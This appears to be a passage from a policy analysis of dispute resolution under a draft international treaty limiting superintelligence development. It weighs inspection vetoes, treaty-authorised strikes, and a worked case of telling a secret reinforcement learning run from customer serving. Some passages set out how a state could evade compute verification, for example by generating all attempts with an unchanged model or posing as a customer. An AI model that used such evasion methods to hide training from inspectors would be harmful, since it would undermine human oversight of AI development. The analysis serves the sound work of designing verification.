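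Governments have argued over such numbers before. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required on-site inspections.

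Supporters of the veto can argue that neither the United States nor China would join an agreement that let the other into its military sites on demand. Both countries would also run their own verification efforts and receive everything the technical body learned. Inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, so the veto matters mainly at undeclared ones, but a government planning a secret run would probably choose an undeclared one.

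### From an unproven charge to an attack

Article XII allows "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government needs "credible evidence" to act, but not the Council's approval. China could veto an inspection of one of its data centres, and the United States could then attack the data centre without a Council vote.

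Article II shortens this step by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A government with credible evidence of an illegal fine-tuning run wouldn't have to show what the run was for. The presumption makes sense for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, but for a run slightly above a cap with unclear counting rules, it could turn a dispute over how to count compute into grounds for a strike.

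Under the draft, protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

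Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a country from defending itself. They set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they act. The threat of attack may also persuade an accused government to open a site to inspectors. But if that government has vetoed both the inspection and the verdict, there will be no ruling for its accuser to wait for.

They also list the June 2025 strikes on Iran among the precedents for Article XII. Under that article, an attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, but the draft doesn't address how an attack can make this harder to check. In Iran, the attacks drove out the people who could have done the checking. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities, but buildings are much easier to watch than containers of uranium.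 A file of model parameters would be even harder to trace after an attack.

An accused government might instead leave the treaty. The draft requires 12 months' notice and obliges the departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The United States and China could also agree to install switches that would let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. A shutdown would be less violent than an air strike, but neither country could safely run its hospitals, banks or armed forces on chips that the other could disable.

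### A training run or a busy month

Suppose one state accuses another of running 3 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, three times the MIRI draft's post-training cap, at a declared site with 1,000 H100s. The accused state says the chips were serving customers all month.

The accuser says that an existing model with 100 billion parameters wrote 1.2 trillion tokens of attempts, which took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and that the operator then trained the model on the best 100 billion tokens, which took another 6 × 10^22. The draft doesn't make clear whether the attempts count towards the cap. If they don't, the run was below it. The parties can leave that question for later and first find out whether anyone changed the model's parameters, because any training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance and this run had none.

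A count of chip-hours won't show whether the site did any training. If chips are a tenth as efficient at generating text as at training, generating the attempts would take about 28 days and the training only 17 hours. The training would use 2.3 per cent of the site's capacity over a 30-day month, and repairs or slack demand could easily leave that much time unexplained.

Checkpoints would be more useful. If the operator had to register a digital fingerprint of its model at random times during the month, any change to the parameters would show up. The MIRI draft requires developers to supply checkpoints only for declared training runs, so a site that claims to be serving customers might have none. Even with fingerprints, the operator could say it had made a small, lawful update. Inspectors would then need the old and new versions to compare their abilities, and could ask for the training records.

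Reruns could test whether the declared model wrote the answers in the operator's records. Inspectors would pick 300 recorded answers at random, put the same questions to the registered model on a trusted computer and check whether it would have produced the same text. At 10,000 tokens an answer, this would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in less than a minute at the speed assumed earlier. If the records came from an ordinary reinforcement learning run, many of the answers should fail to match, because the parameters change after every batch.

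A careful cheat could pass this test by having the unchanged model write all the attempts in one large round and then training on them. Every attempt would match because the declared model had written it. Inspectors would then have to find out who had requested the attempts.

Serving real customers means receiving their questions and sending text back. At about four bytes a token, 1.2 trillion tokens make 4.8 terabytes of text. If only a small part of that left the data centre, the operator would have to explain the difference, although a service that hides its model's reasoning would also send out much less than it generated. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an early-stage proposal to route all data into and out of a data centre through optical fibres that split the signal, so that each side receives its own copy. Encryption would still hide the contents unless the parties arranged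 for inspectors to read them.

The requests might reveal a reinforcement learning run, which typically involves requesting 16 or more answers to each of thousands of problems that a program can check. But some customers also use repeated sampling, and the accused state could set up a company to pose as such a customer. Inspectors would have to find out whether the company had a business and what it did with the answers.

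### What the evidence would expose

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the model | Whether the parameters changed | How often a laboratory updates its models |
| Copies of the model | How its abilities changed | The model itself, if someone steals it |
| Reruns of recorded answers | Whether the declared model wrote them | Customers' questions and the operator's software |
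| Customer accounts and traffic | Whether customers existed | Who uses the service, including the armed forces |
| Chip and power records | When training may have taken place | How reliable the site is and how fast it can expand |

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder because it can expose sensitive information. One large cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Even summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that its rival stores today.

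A state that fears such inferences will release less. The remaining doubt leads to demands for more access, which the state has even more reason to refuse. So if inspectors in the customer-service case asked for complete logs at the start, an innocent government might refuse for reasons unrelated to training.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors should be able to find out whether a state complied without learning everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. For example, the reruns could take place on a sealed computer inside the accused country. The two states would examine the computer beforehand and wipe or destroy it afterwards, and it would report only how many answers matched. The accuser would never hold the model or read a customer's question.

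Inspectors could also start with the least revealing evidence. They would compare fingerprints first and stop if these matched and the traffic looked normal. If the fingerprints differed, inspectors would have a specific reason to ask for reruns, and then for the accounts behind suspicious requests. Daley warns that researchers have tested methods of limiting disclosure only on a few narrow tasks, and that nobody has shown these methods would protect secrets from a hostile state throughout a treaty system.

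The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, because chips round numbers differently. They could work this out before any treaty existed, with an experiment like the one in 1988. Each state would let the other's scientists record a known reinforcement learning run and a month of ordinary customer service on the same 1,000 chips, and both would publish how often the tests mistook one workload for the other. Daley points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and says that a similar group for AI would have to work much faster.

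### Who has to prove what

Dividing the burden of proof between the accuser and the accused would be fairer than placing it all on one side. The accuser would first have to offer something specific, such as a sensor reading, a date and a site, or a credible witness. The operator would then have to produce the records that the treaty required it to keep. If the accuser had to prove the whole charge, the accused state could defeat it by withholding records that only it had, and if the accused had to prove its innocence, a rival could make up a charge to force it to disclose secrets.

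The MIRI draft already puts much of the burden on operators, who must switch off their chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about them. Similarly, the IAEA can say that it can't vouch for Iran's uranium without having to show that any is missing.

Missing records should count against an operator, but they don't prove that it trained a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors see a 10 per cent chance of a secret training run before asking for the logs. Honest operators lose their logs 2 per cent of the time, and cheats destroy theirs half the time. If the logs are missing, the chance of a secret run rises to about 74 per cent. That would justify switching off chips or sending more inspectors, but it would be a poor basis for an air strike, because about one in four states accused on this evidence would be innocent.

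The presumption in Article II should apply only after someone has established that an unauthorised training run took place, because it can't help inspectors determine whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. The draft would be safer if Article XII also required a higher standard of proof for military action than for sanctions.

### Whether the work stops meanwhile

Article XI has no general rule on whether disputed work may continue. Under Article IV, the technical body can pause a declared training run that shows worrying abilities, and a government that discovers an illegal run must halt it. Neither provision fits the case where a state denies any training is going on. The technical body could use its power to have the chips switched off, but that would also cut off any real customers.

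Letting everything continue during the five days that the accused state has to answer would be risky, because 1,000 H100s can perform about 4.3 × 10^23 operations in that time at the training speed assumed earlier. The training updates in the alleged run would take only 17 hours.

The parties could instead freeze the model while the service keeps running. The operator would load a version with a registered fingerprint and lock its parameters, and inspectors would check the fingerprint every hour. Serving customers doesn't require changing the model, so a state that was telling the truth would lose almost nothing, and any state that refused the freeze would have to explain why.

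A freeze wouldn't stop the operator from collecting attempts and training on them elsewhere. Inspectors could partly address this by storing everything the model wrote during the dispute in an encrypted copy that neither state could open alone. If a suspicious new model later appeared, they could open the copy and check whether the new model had learned from that text. They should also seal a copy of the model's current parameters, since the operator might otherwise restore the old version and delete the new one.

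The freeze should lapse after, say, ten days unless the technical body found enough evidence to renew it, and the accused state should not be able to veto the renewal. The treaty could require an accuser whose evidence proved to be fabricated to pay for the disruption. If the alleged run was already over, a freeze could not prevent it, and inspectors would first need to find out whether anyone had copied the trained model to another site.
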